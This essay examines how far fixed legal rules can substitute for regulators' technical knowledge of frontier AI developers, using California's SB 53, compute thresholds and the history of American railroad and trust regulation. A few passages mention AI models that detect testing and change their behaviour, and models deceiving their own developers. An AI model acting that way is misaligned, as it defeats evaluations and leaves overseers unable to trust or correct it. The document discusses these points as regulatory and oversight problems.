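# Information asymmetry between regulators and frontier AI developers: how far fixed rules can replace technical knowledge

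## What a regulator does not know, and what a written rule can do about it

Information asymmetry in regulation means that a firm knows facts about its product or conduct that its regulator does not. This is usually the case. A railroad knows its own costs, and a chemical plant its own waste, better than any official does. A legislature can respond by writing fixed rules into statute, so that the officials who apply them need little judgement of their own. Or it can build up public knowledge by creating a commission, a standing public body with several members that investigates an industry and decides cases or writes rules for it. Many real arrangements mix the two. The choice has come up again with artificial intelligence (AI), because a handful of companies build the most capable models and hold most of the knowledge about them.

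Frontier developers are firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law defines the term in its own way. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above a set amount of computation, and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such firms hold unreleased models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that some of these are more capable than anything the public can use. The firms also hold their training records, internal test results and logs of how people use their systems. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) treats the logs as the primary source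 on how a system behaves in practice. Use inside the company is the hardest for outsiders to see, because it produces no customer complaints or press reviews. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal versions of models that comply with any request, and internal systems that may have access to the company's code and the ability to start new training runs.

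### Three gaps in knowledge

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the model scores low. The regulator has not seen the score, which is in the developer's files. It also does not know whether the testers tried hard to draw out the ability, because it did not observe their conduct. And nobody, including the developer, may know whether a low score on this test means that the model is harmless outside it. These three gaps call for different remedies, though people often group them together as "opacity".

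A legal duty to publish or report information can close the gap between regulator and developer when someone at the firm can write the missing information down. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Its maker keeps the method as a trade secret, but the method is fairly simple statistics, and a trained reviewer could assess it if given access. Much of what outsiders don't know about frontier models is of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal evaluations. Disclosure has drawbacks, since companies have some good reasons to withhold such information, including the security of the model.

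A firm's conduct is harder to verify, because a report gives only the firm's own account of it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Kwon and Casper point out that officials receive these summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them. The reports can also go out of date. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools through February. By March it may be a substantially different system, though no single change looked large enough to disclose.

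Disclosure still helps, because it leaves a statement on record that an employee, a journalist or a court can later compare with what happened, and SB 53 forbids materially false statements about compliance. But someone has to make that comparison. Most large developers now publish safety frameworks, which are plans for assessing and controlling severe risks from their models, yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few outside assessments of whether developers follow them and no standardised external audits.

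The remaining gap consists of facts that neither the firm nor the regulator knows, so no disclosure can supply them. Developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, and their tests predict its later behaviour poorly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so disclosing those scores to a regulator would not have revealed the fault.

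Rost argues that when a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, even full access to its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and training logs does not solve the problem. The wider pattern he describes rests on one analyst's ratings of six cases, and he offers it as a hypothesis. A law can order a firm to run new tests, which may reveal something neither the firm nor the regulator knew and which the firm can then disclose. This helps only where a method of finding out exists.

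### Rules, standards and four kinds of duty

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. The lawmaker fixes the content of a rule, such as a numerical limit, before anyone acts. An official or judge works out the content of a standard, such as "reasonable" or "unfair", when applying it. A lawmaker therefore needs the relevant knowledge when writing a rule, whereas under a standard, whoever decides a case must have or acquire that knowledge when the case arises. Economists have since formalized this comparison.

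SB 53 contains both rules and standards. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, which is a rule. A large developer must also describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company, which is a standard because the statute does not define "extensively". Applying the 15-day rule can also depend on a standard. For example, one kind of critical safety incident is a model's use of deception against its own developer in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deciding whether the 15 days have begun then requires a judgement about the model, which the developer makes first.

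Duties also differ in what they require the firm to do. A prescribed design sets the method. For example, a law might order every developer to keep its model weights on machines with no internet connection. A performance rule sets a result and leaves the method to the firm. It might require that a model refuse 99 out of 100 dangerous requests in an official test. (Both examples are invented.) A management-based rule requires the firm to write, follow and document its own plan for controlling a risk. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework covering ten topics. A disclosure duty requires the firm to publish information or report it to an authority, as with the 15-day incident report.

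None of these removes the regulator's need for technical knowledge, but they differ in when that knowledge is needed. Someone needs it to write the rule, to detect a breach, and to revise the rule when the technology changes.

| Duty | To write it | To detect a breach | To revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed design | Which method works, for every firm the law covers | Whether the firm has installed it | Whether a better method has appeared |
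| Performance rule | What result is safe enough, and what test measures it | Test results the regulator can trust or reproduce | Whether the test still tracks the harm |
| Management-based rule | Which risks a plan must cover | Whether the plan is any good, and whether staff follow it | What the better plans at other firms contain |
| Disclosure duty | Which facts to ask for | Whether the report is true and complete | Which new facts have come to matter |

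A prescribed design is hard to write into a rule but fairly easy to enforce, since an inspector can check whether the machine has a network cable. A legislature can draft a management-based rule while knowing little about the technology, but whoever enforces it has the difficult job of telling a serious plan from an empty one. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures; developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. An official with no technical staff could confirm that a framework exists and covers the ten topics, but little else.

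Performance rules are a natural middle way in many industries, but for AI neither regulators nor developers know enough to draft them well. Mature safety-critical industries often have reliability figures to meet, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical assurance that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. A legislature could still write a number into law, but it could not say how safe a system that met it would be.

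Disclosure duties are the least demanding rules to draft, but a report doesn't inform a regulator if nobody there can interpret it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out what developers could usefully report, from upcoming training runs to near misses, and what a government body needs in order to receive it: the ability to keep secrets, the technical competence to draw conclusions, the authority and resources to act, and independence. The paper calls this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to grow.

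### One threshold, from drafting to revision

Several laws now in force contain a compute threshold, which is an amount of computation used in training above which legal duties apply. For example, a duty might apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is one elementary calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The threshold determines who has the duty, but not what the duty is.

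*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one NVIDIA A100, a processor in common use for AI at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 530,000 processor-weeks, or 10,000 processors running continuously for a year. The paper estimates that the computing alone would cost roughly $70 million, on optimistic assumptions.

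The rule takes one line to write. Heim and Koessler give good reasons for choosing training compute: it is a single number, it is easy to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training starts but cannot easily cut it without getting a weaker model. A legislature can adopt the rule while knowing very little about what models at that level can do. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, says that the definitions built on 10^26 operations have no strong technical basis, and that no model on the market had crossed that line when American officials first used it.

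Even a single computation threshold requires a technical choice about what to count. After the main training run, developers train a model further to improve it, and California's SB 53 counts that later computation towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler would leave it out as impractical to measure, and they noted that the field had no standard counting method. A model that used 0.95 × 10^26 operations in its main run and a further 10 per cent of that in later training would exceed the threshold under SB 53 but not under their method. In 2024 they estimated that later training usually came to about 1 per cent of the main run, so the choice seldom mattered. It matters more when developers concentrate on later training, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports OpenAI did with GPT-5.

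The evidence of a breach consists of the developer's own records of which processors ran, for how long, on what data, and to train what model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the American, European and British arrangements and finds that all of them rely on figures the companies report, with no independent technical way to check those figures or to learn whether a company has left out a training run.

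Heim and Koessler count outside verification among the strengths of the measure, because cloud companies that rent out processors can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model. Ansari agrees that billing records are usable today, but each provider sees only its own customers, and there are no such records for a developer that runs its own data centre. Software that recognises AI training from power draw and network traffic has reached 95 per cent accuracy where the user cooperates, but nobody has tested it systematically against a user who is trying to hide the training. Counters built into the chips would be better evidence, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread enough.

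An authority can usually demand records only from a company that the law covers, but it needs those records to show that the law covers the company. Kwon and Casper find this problem worst for models that never leave the company, since nothing on the outside prompts anyone to ask. It may matter little for the largest developers, because few people doubt that they exceed the threshold. It matters more for a smaller firm near the threshold and for an unreleased model that nobody outside the company has heard of.

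The training compute threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, but compute is only indirectly linked to risk. More computation tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, say that none of these links is perfect and call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Each link also shifts as methods change. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less computation. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) and reproduce much of its ability with a fraction of the computation. A developer can also use more computation after training, by letting the finished model work longer on each question. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which would take 10^26 operations of training in a model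 that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, and the paper reports no measurements behind them, but such a model would fall a hundred times below a threshold of 10^26 operations.

These changes are reasons to lower the threshold, but there are also reasons to raise it. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, many of which may be far from the frontier by then. Heim and Koessler say it is not obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. To decide, an official would need the knowledge that a single number was supposed to make unnecessary: what models just below the threshold can do, what models well above it have turned out not to do, and how fast training methods are improving. Developers hold much of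 this knowledge, and some of it is not known to anyone.

Leaving the number unchanged does not solve the problem. LawAI, a legal research group, warned California's expert panel that without updates a law may soon stop covering the systems it was written for, and that this is what to expect by default. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, taking into account tests that parties other than the developer can verify, and leaves the decision to the legislature. Maldonado would have a federal technical centre write a definition based on capabilities, in consultation with industry. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that updating the criteria would be easy even for a body with the power to do it, and proposes regulating the large companies themselves, whatever models they are training. All of these plans still require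 someone in government to understand the technology.

This would not much trouble defenders of thresholds such as Heim and Koessler, who want the number only as a first filter to help officials decide which models to evaluate more closely and to spare everyone else the paperwork. Such a filter is useful, but the closer evaluation still needs people who can carry it out or judge it, and a statute cannot supply them by setting a threshold. How much technical knowledge does a fixed rule make unnecessary, and how much does it only postpone the need for or shift to another office? Can anyone oversee a few frontier developers who know so much more than the officials do?

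## Railroad commissions and rates fixed by statute, 1869 to 1910

After the Civil War, American states that tried to control what railroads charged had to choose between fixed rules and a commission. A farmer with only one line nearby paid what the company asked, and nobody outside the company could tell whether the rate was fair. Even the company could not calculate exactly what one carload of wheat cost to carry, because all the traffic shared the same track, bridges and stations. The common law already forbade railroads to charge unreasonable fares or to discriminate between similar customers, but these duties were standards, and juries worked out what they meant case by case. Between 1869 and 1874 Massachusetts, Illinois and Wisconsin each tried a different replacement for these standards.

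### Massachusetts: a commission that could only recommend

The Massachusetts Board of Railroad Commissioners, created in 1869, had three members and very little power to give orders. *State Railroad Commissions* (Crafts, 1883), a history of the board's first ten years from the publisher of the trade paper *Railroad Gazette*, reports that the board could inspect any line, investigate accidents, hear complaints and require companies to hand over their rates and contracts. If it thought a fare too high, it told the company so in writing and reported the matter to the legislature. Charles Francis Adams Jr., a lawyer who had written several articles on railroads and was the reputed author of the bill that created the board, served for the whole decade and largely directed its policy.

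Massachusetts had required annual returns from the railroads all along, but the commissioners soon found that they could not use the figures. Each company kept its books in its own way, and some entered permanent improvements as operating expenses. When the board asked for lower rates, managers replied that their rates only just covered expenses and fair dividends, and the board could not check this. It persuaded the legislature to let it prescribe a uniform system of accounts, and it hired an experienced railroad accountant, who settled the details with the companies' auditors. The returns were of little use for comparison until operating expenses were defined.

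The board also proposed that the state take over the Fitchburg Railroad and run it as an example to the others, charging only enough to cover expenses, renewals and interest. This would have given officials their own cost figures, but the legislature turned the proposal down.

Some people expected the board to write a general schedule of rates, and the legislature instructed it to study the question. The commissioners were the state's own specialists, but after studying the subject they concluded that they did not know enough to write a schedule and advised against one. They reported that the lines differed so much that a reasonable rate for one might ruin another, and that only people who knew a line's business could revise its charges.

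Crafts says that the companies promptly followed nearly all the board's recommendations on complaints. After a collision at Revere in 1871 killed about thirty people, the board pressed for train brakes, wider use of the telegraph and better signals, and many lines gradually adopted them. His account is admiring and doesn't show how much of this was due to publicity. The board may have asked mainly for changes it expected to get. The damages from Revere gave every company a reason of its own to buy brakes. The legislature, whose right to control the railroads nobody disputed, could also have turned any recommendation into law.

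### Illinois and Wisconsin: maximum rates

Midwestern farmers wanted lower railroad rates and did not believe that advice would produce them. Many belonged to the Grange, a farmers' organisation, which is why people called the rate laws of the 1870s the Granger laws.

In 1871 Illinois passed a law on railroad rate discrimination, which its Supreme Court struck down in 1873. *The Novice Administrative State* (Glock, 2023), a history of the early commissions, explains that the court objected to the lack of a jury trial for the companies and suggested a remedy in its opinion. Under a new act passed in 1873, the state's Railroad and Warehouse Commission drew up a schedule of reasonable maximum rates for each company. The schedule was prima facie evidence, so a court presumed it correct until the railroad proved otherwise.

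Setting a figure for every line demanded far more knowledge from officials than the Massachusetts law did. But an error did less harm than it would have done in a statute, because a railroad that thought its rate too low could bring its costs to court and try to prove it. This gave the company a reason to disclose what it knew. The railroads fought the law at first. The Caucus Blog's *Clothed with a public interest* (2020) says that they moved to comply after the United States Supreme Court upheld state regulation. The court did so in 1877, when it approved the Granger laws of four states together, as Miller recounts.

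Wisconsin's Potter Law of 1874 set maximum railroad rates in the statute itself. It classified railroads by the amount of business they did, and it classified freight as well. A court applying the law had little to decide. In *Ackley v. Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway Co*, an 1874 case over carloads of lumber, Justice Lyon of the Wisconsin Supreme Court began by placing the railroad in class A and the lumber in class G.

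The legislature had to know in advance what rate each class of railroad could bear on each class of goods, and its main informants were the companies. The president of the Chicago, Milwaukee & St. Paul told the governor that the law would cut the company's freight rates by about 25 per cent and its net income by more than three-quarters. The president of the Chicago & Northwestern put the cut in rates at 30 per cent. Both men had a stake in the outcome, and the state had no uniform accounts against which to check their figures.

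From Massachusetts, Adams called the Potter Law the most ignorant in the history of railroad legislation. His objection to fixed maximum rates drew on British experience. *The Railroad Problem* (Adams, 1878) describes a British railway charter of 1844 with 381 sections, one of which capped the charge at threepence a mile for a horse, mule or ass and a penny for a calf or pig. A parliamentary committee reported in 1872 that such limits had failed every time Parliament enacted them. The committee also considered having officials revise the rates periodically, but found this impracticable because nobody could say what standard the officials should use.

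### Why Wisconsin repealed its law

The railroads resisted the Potter Law and lost in the state's courts, but the legislature repealed it in 1876. For many years the standard explanation for the repeal was economic. Arthur Hadley, later president of Yale, wrote in 1885 that the rates left nothing for fixed charges, that no Wisconsin railroad paid a dividend in the law's second year, and that construction stopped. He wrote that the men who had passed the law hurried to repeal it.

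Detrick (1903), in *The Effects of the Granger Acts*, tested this account against figures that the railroads had supplied to *Poor's Manual*, an investors' yearbook. He compared the four Granger states (Illinois, Wisconsin, Minnesota and Iowa) with four neighbours that had no such laws (Indiana, Michigan, Nebraska and Missouri). In 1874 and 1875, while the laws were in force, railroad mileage grew by 6 per cent in the Granger states and 4.1 per cent in the others. Wisconsin, which had the harshest law, grew fastest of the eight, at 8.7 per cent. Its railroads' average net earnings were 30 per cent above their level of 1871 and 1872, compared with 15 per cent for the four neighbours. Railroads paid no dividends in eighteen states in 1874, and in eighteen in 1875. Detrick blamed the railroads' troubles on the financial panic of 1873, which cut new construction across the country from about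 5,800 miles a year to 2,300.

Detrick's figures refute the claim that construction stopped, but they do not show that the law did no harm. He emphasizes Wisconsin's 36.6 per cent growth in mileage from 1873 to 1875, but most of that came in 1873, before the law existed. Companies may also have finished lines in 1874 that they had begun earlier. Net earnings grew no faster than mileage, so earnings per mile were flat at best. That would explain the missing dividends, although heavy building just before a panic could have held down earnings per mile even without the statute. Detrick warns that his earnings figures rest on too narrow a base.

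He also lists what the two big companies earned for carrying a ton one mile. Between 1873 and 1875, this fell from 2.50 to 2.10 cents (16 per cent) on the Milwaukee line and from 2.35 to 2.10 cents (11 per cent) on the Northwestern. Rates were already falling before the law and kept falling after it. The drops were much smaller than the two presidents had predicted, but the figures cover lines in several states, so the cut inside Wisconsin may have been steeper.

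Other writers give political explanations. William Larrabee, a former governor of Iowa whom Detrick quotes, claimed that the companies never fully obeyed the Granger laws and made a show of obedience only to turn people against the laws. In his view, the states gave up fixed rates because they hoped commissions would work better. The Wisconsin Court System's *Articles on Wisconsin legal history* attributes the repeal to the railroads' success in electing a friendlier legislature, which also stripped the state's railroad commission of many of its powers.

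The political account fits Detrick's numbers better, but the economic one may still explain some of the votes. People who believed the law was keeping investors away had a reason to repeal it even if they were wrong. Wisconsin had no trusted figures of its own to correct them, so the companies' forecasts of ruin influenced the debate over repeal, as they had the debate over passage.

### The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887

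In 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate railroad journeys that crossed their borders. The next year Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act and set up the five-member Interstate Commerce Commission to apply it.

Section 1 required all charges to be "reasonable and just", the old common-law standard, which the Act did not define. The Commission heard complaints and ordered changes, but it needed a court to enforce an order, and the court could take new evidence. In an 1896 case involving the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific Railway, the Supreme Court rebuked railroads for withholding most of their evidence from the Commission and then presenting it in court. The Commission, whose job was to learn the business, was therefore deciding cases on less evidence than the judges who reviewed its orders. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the Commission could find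 a past rate unreasonable but could not set the rate for the future.

Section 4 was much closer to a fixed rule. It forbade a railroad to charge more for a shorter haul than for a longer one that included it, over the same line in the same direction. Section 6 made the companies publish their rates, so an official could detect a breach with a rate sheet and a map, without knowing anything about costs.

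But a railroad could have a decent reason for such a rate. Suppose a steamboat also served the far town, but only the railroad served the town halfway. The railroad had to match the steamboat's price or lose the traffic, and even at the low price that traffic helped pay for the track. Congress therefore limited the ban in two ways. The Commission could authorise exceptions in special cases, after investigation, and the ban applied only to hauls made "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions".

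To get an exception, a company had to ask for one and give its reasons. But the qualifying words also let it decide privately that circumstances differed and charge what it liked until somebody challenged it. The Commission accepted this second route in 1887, in its first major ruling on the clause, though it intended competition between railroads subject to the Act to count as an excuse only in rare cases.

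The Supreme Court removed that limit in 1897, in *Interstate Commerce Commission v. Alabama Midland Railway*. The railroad charged $3.22 a ton to carry phosphate rock to Troy, Alabama, and $3.00 to carry it through Troy to Montgomery, about 50 miles farther. More railroads competed at Montgomery, and the court held that such competition could make the circumstances dissimilar. Competition was the usual reason for a low long-haul rate, so the exception now covered most of the cases the rule was meant to prohibit. Justice Harlan wrote in dissent that the decision went far to make the Commission "a useless body for all practical purposes".

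Section 20 let the Commission require annual reports and specific answers to its questions, and prescribe a uniform system of accounts if it found that practicable. But the Act provided no good way to compel a company that refused. In 1905 the Supreme Court held that the federal trial courts had no jurisdiction to order the Lake Shore and Michigan Southern Railway to file the report the Commission had demanded.

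Congress first restored the Commission's power to obtain information. The Hepburn Act of 1906 let the Commission prescribe every account and record a railroad kept, forbade the company to keep any others, and opened all of them to the Commission's examiners at any time. It made false entries a crime and let courts order a company to report. The same Act gave the Commission power to set maximum rates after a complaint and a hearing. Judges also began to defer to the Commission. According to Glock, by 1912 the Supreme Court reviewed the facts behind an order only to see whether substantial evidence supported it, the test it had used for jury verdicts.

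The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 then deleted the words about similar circumstances from Section 4. To charge more for a shorter haul, a railroad now had to apply to the Commission and justify the exception, and the railroad was the party that knew why its rates differed. The Act also let the Commission suspend a proposed rate increase while it investigated, and required the railroad to prove the increase was reasonable.

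The redrafted clause was stricter than the 1887 version, but it required officials to make more judgments. For every application, they had to decide whether competition at a particular town was real and how large a difference in rates it justified. By 1910 the Commission could use the companies' books to help make these decisions. The books could show what a company earned and spent, but still not what it had cost to carry a single carload.

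### Who sat on the commissions

The usual history of these bodies is that reformers created them to bring experts into government. Glock disputes this. He argues that their supporters mainly wanted a substitute for juries, which they thought inconsistent and prejudiced against railroads. A jury heard one case and went home, whereas a commission heard the same kind of case for years and could arrive at a steady view of what "reasonable" meant. Courts valued that steadiness. Kentucky's highest court struck down a law in 1896 that let juries penalise any rate they found unreasonable, because no company could know beforehand what a jury would say. A federal court had upheld Iowa's law in 1888 because a commission there announced the rates in advance. The same consideration explains why many farmers' advocates opposed a federal commission. Representative John Reagan of Texas, who proposed an early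 version of the 1887 Act, wanted juries to enforce it and suspected that the railroads preferred a commission. (Later critics would charge that this one had come to serve them.)

Glock used commission histories, public announcements and obituaries to trace the backgrounds of every appointee to five federal commissions from 1887 to 1935. He classed appointees as lawyers if they had practised law, as politicians if they had held elective office or a party post (excluding purely legal offices such as district attorney), and as academics if they had taught in higher education or held a graduate degree in a subject other than law. He generally counted appointees as having experience in the field if they had worked in the regulated industry or written about it. One person could fall into several groups.

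| Commission and year created | Appointees | Lawyers | Politicians | Academics | Experience in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate Commerce (1887) | 43 | 30 | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| Federal Trade (1914) | 25 | 19 | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Federal Radio (1927), later Federal Communications | 17 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Federal Power (1930) | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Securities and Exchange (1934) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

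About half of the railroad commissioners had some railroad experience, under a loose definition that included a former brakeman. Of those 22, 14 had gained their most important experience in a state or federal railroad agency. The first appointments were openly political. President Cleveland gave one seat to a defeated congressman and another to a former state senator who told him that he lacked a broad knowledge of railway issues. Newspapers paid most attention to each man's home region. Supporters expected the members to learn in office, and the Act gave them six-year terms. "Men become good commissioners by being commissioners", said Walker Hines, a railroad attorney. When Congress wanted trained specialists, it usually put them in ordinary departments. For example, a veterinary scientist ran the Bureau of Animal Industry for 21 years.

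This is good evidence that commissioners did not need outside expertise to be appointed before the late 1920s, but weaker evidence that expertise did not matter. Glock counted only commissioners, and supporters of the commissions often expected the staff to have the technical knowledge. A delegate to New York's constitutional convention of 1915 said that a conservation commission should hire experts as needed and should not itself consist of specialists. Massachusetts had done much the same when its board employed an accountant.

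The early Massachusetts appointments also fit the thesis badly. Crafts says that Adams had already made a special study of railroads and was known for it when he joined the board, and that his first two colleagues were an experienced engineer and a merchant who had worked to speed up freight deliveries. A congressman whom Glock quotes disagreed, saying that the members came from ordinary walks of life and that Adams was no railroad authority when he joined.

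The counts also have limits. Glock admits that expertise was the hardest category to judge and that obituaries leave things out. For the Federal Trade Commission, he looked only for people who had worked on antitrust in government or written about it, so its low figure is not comparable with the others. In his figures, the share of members with railroad experience changed little within the railroad commission itself, from 13 of the 27 appointed up to 1920 to 9 of the 16 appointed afterwards. The rise in expertise he finds came mostly from new commissions in newer fields.

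His study revises the usual story most on where the knowledge came from. In 1869 there were few independent railroad experts to appoint, and most people who understood the business worked for the companies. The commissions trained some experts of their own, and the 14 members who came to the federal body from other public railroad agencies suggest that this worked. But the training took years and depended on keeping people in office. The economist Frank Dixon complained in 1905 that a state commissioner with a two-year term had to leave just as he was becoming useful.

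## Commission or rules of law: the American trust debate of 1911 to 1914

While the Interstate Commerce Commission was gaining power over the railroads, the growth of trusts led Americans to argue about whether the rest of industry needed a commission too. Trusts were large combinations that brought former competitors under one control. *The Origins of the FTC* (Winerman, 2003), a legal history, reports that at least 303 firms disappeared through mergers in every year from 1898 to 1902, and that at least 42 of the new combinations each controlled more than 70 per cent of an industry. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbade combinations "in restraint of trade" and attempts to monopolise, but it did not specify which business practices these words covered.

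In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil and announced that the Sherman Act forbade only unreasonable restraints of trade, a reading lawyers call the rule of reason. This made trust law openly a standard rather than a fixed rule, so whoever decided a case had to judge what was reasonable in that industry. The main candidates in the 1912 presidential election disagreed about who should make that judgment.

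### Courts, a commission, or both

President William Howard Taft, a former judge, trusted the courts. He told Congress in 1911 that the common law had made the rule of reason so clear that judges would need no discretion to apply it. *All I Really Need to Know About Antitrust I Learned in 1912* (Crane, 2015) describes a speech that October in Pocatello, Idaho, in which Taft said he had challenged William Jennings Bryan, a former Democratic presidential candidate, to name a combination in restraint of trade that the Court's new decisions would permit, and had received no answer. Taft's administration brought 58 cases in the 22 months after the Standard Oil decision.

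But a court that found a trust unlawful still had to decide what to do with it. Standard Oil was a holding company, so the court could simply separate the companies it owned. American Tobacco was harder to divide. Talks over how to do it frustrated Taft's Attorney General, and the resulting order, issued in November 1911, drew heavy criticism. Even if the meaning of "unreasonable" was as clear as Taft believed, a judge needed to know a good deal about a business to divide it sensibly.

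Theodore Roosevelt, Taft's predecessor, ran in 1912 for the new Progressive Party. He thought that large combinations were permanent and that breaking them up did little good. In 1903 he had secured a Bureau of Corporations, a federal office that could compel companies to hand over information, which the president could publish. One of its reports found that railroads were still giving illegal rebates on oil shipments, and Congress changed the law as the Bureau recommended. In an earlier inquiry into the meat packers, Roosevelt had the Bureau share the companies' documents with his prosecutors, but in 1906 a federal court ruled that the individual defendants were immune from prosecution because the government had in effect forced them to supply the information.

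Roosevelt now wanted a commission with much wider authority. When he accepted his party's nomination in August 1912, he asked for "complete power to regulate and control all the great industrial concerns" in interstate business. The commission would tell any honest businessman in advance what he could lawfully do. Firms that accepted its supervision and obeyed its orders would be safe from antitrust prosecution. As a last resort it might control monopoly prices, as the Interstate Commerce Commission already controlled some railroad rates.

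Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who began advising the Democratic candidate, Woodrow Wilson, in August 1912, distrusted big business far more than Roosevelt did. He denied that the largest firms were efficient. In 1911 he had proposed that courts should presume a restraint of trade illegal when the firm behind it controlled 40 per cent of a market. This would have put a number into the law, though someone would still have had to define the market.

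Brandeis also wanted a commission, but he told a Senate committee in 1911 that no agency was yet ready to approve business combinations in advance. He said one might do it fairly easily after it had gathered a "large volume of information, daily added to" on each important industry. On 30 September 1912 he sent Wilson a text saying "We need" an administrative board with broad powers to enforce the Sherman Act and regulate competition. Wilson changed "We need" to "We probably need".

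### Wilson's case against the commission

Wilson wanted Congress to name and forbid the practices that had built the trusts, and to punish the individuals responsible. In a passage reproduced in *Woodrow Wilson on the New Freedom*, he says that there can be no fair play between individuals and trusts without the "resolute interference" of the government. But he objected to officials directing companies. As early as 1908 he had distinguished between a law that forbids a transaction, which he approved of, and administrative control of how a company behaves, which he called socialist.

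His argument is scattered across campaign speeches and the book he made from them, *The New Freedom* (1913). Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A commission that supervises the trusts will tell businessmen how to run their businesses, under rules it makes for itself (a claim about power).
2. The trusts have most of the knowledge and ability that this work requires, so the officials will have to learn the business from them (information).
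3. Officials who depend on the trusts for their knowledge will come to follow the trusts' guidance (information, with a result for power).
4. The more the government can restrain a trust, the more reason the trust has to capture the government (power).
5. If only experts understand the decisions, citizens no longer govern themselves (power).
6. Congress already knows how the trusts crushed their rivals, and lawyers can define those methods (information).

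Wilson concluded that Congress should forbid the methods by statute and should not set up a commission to supervise monopolies.

The claim that officials would have to learn from the trusts is partly an inference. Wilson comes closest to it in *The New Freedom*, where he compares the government to the senior partner in a firm and the trusts to the junior partner. He writes that when the junior partner has the energy and "a great deal of the genius", the senior partner's supervision will not amount to much. He also complained that Roosevelt had taken the whole plan from the men who ran United States Steel.

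He was more explicit about capture, writing that big businessmen "must capture the government, in order not to be restrained too much by it". This argument would apply even to a commission that knew everything, since its knowledge would make it more worth capturing. Dependence, by contrast, would remain a problem even if the companies did not try to influence anyone, because officials would still see the industry as the companies do.

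Wilson's objection to experts also rules out the obvious way to make officials less dependent on the trusts, which is to hire people who already understand the industries. In September 1912 he asked what citizens were for if "a small number of gentlemen" were the only ones who understood the job.

Roosevelt's record gave Wilson some good evidence. As president, Roosevelt had reached a "gentlemen's agreement" with U.S. Steel, later extended to International Harvester, that gave the companies a chance to correct problems without going to court. Both companies were among the banker J. P. Morgan's interests. When the Attorney General considered suing International Harvester in 1907, the head of the Bureau of Corporations pointed out that Morgan's interests supported the administration's policy. Roosevelt then ordered that no suit go ahead without his clearance. In 1908 he backed an unsuccessful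 bill to let companies register with the Bureau and submit their contracts to it. Crane says Morgan's bank apparently drafted the bill.

In the financial panic of 1907 Roosevelt also let U.S. Steel buy a rival, Tennessee Coal & Iron. Morgan had proposed the purchase, which rescued an investment firm and calmed the stock market. Roosevelt could hardly have determined in the middle of a panic how good a bargain it was, and historians still disagree. Winerman cites an estimate that U.S. Steel paid no more than a quarter of what the company was worth, but another historian describes the company as unprofitable and badly managed.

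In these cases, companies had influence over officials who had wide discretion and few legal limits. The cases are weaker evidence against a commission that holds hearings and answers to courts. Wilson himself had accepted such commissions for some industries. As governor of New Jersey, he secured a strong public utilities law that let a commission investigate companies and set their rates.

### Roosevelt's reply

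Roosevelt's direct answer to Wilson was mostly about power. Wilson had said in a speech at Sioux Falls that the history of liberty was the history of limits on government. Roosevelt replied in *The Liberty Of The People*, recorded on 22 September 1912, that this was true of medieval Europe, where kings and barons held all the power, but not of twentieth-century America. He argued that limiting government now would leave the people at the mercy of corporations that only government could check.

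Roosevelt made his argument about information in other messages and letters. In 1908 he told Congress that executive oversight should replace the "occasional and necessarily inadequate and one-sided action" of the courts. A judge learns about an industry only when someone sues, and mainly from the evidence the two sides choose to present. A legislature that passes a general law may not look at the industry again for years. A commission can follow the same companies from year to year and notice a change before anyone sues. Roosevelt described the first step in a letter to Bryan in October 1912: "Demand the right to know what they're doing".

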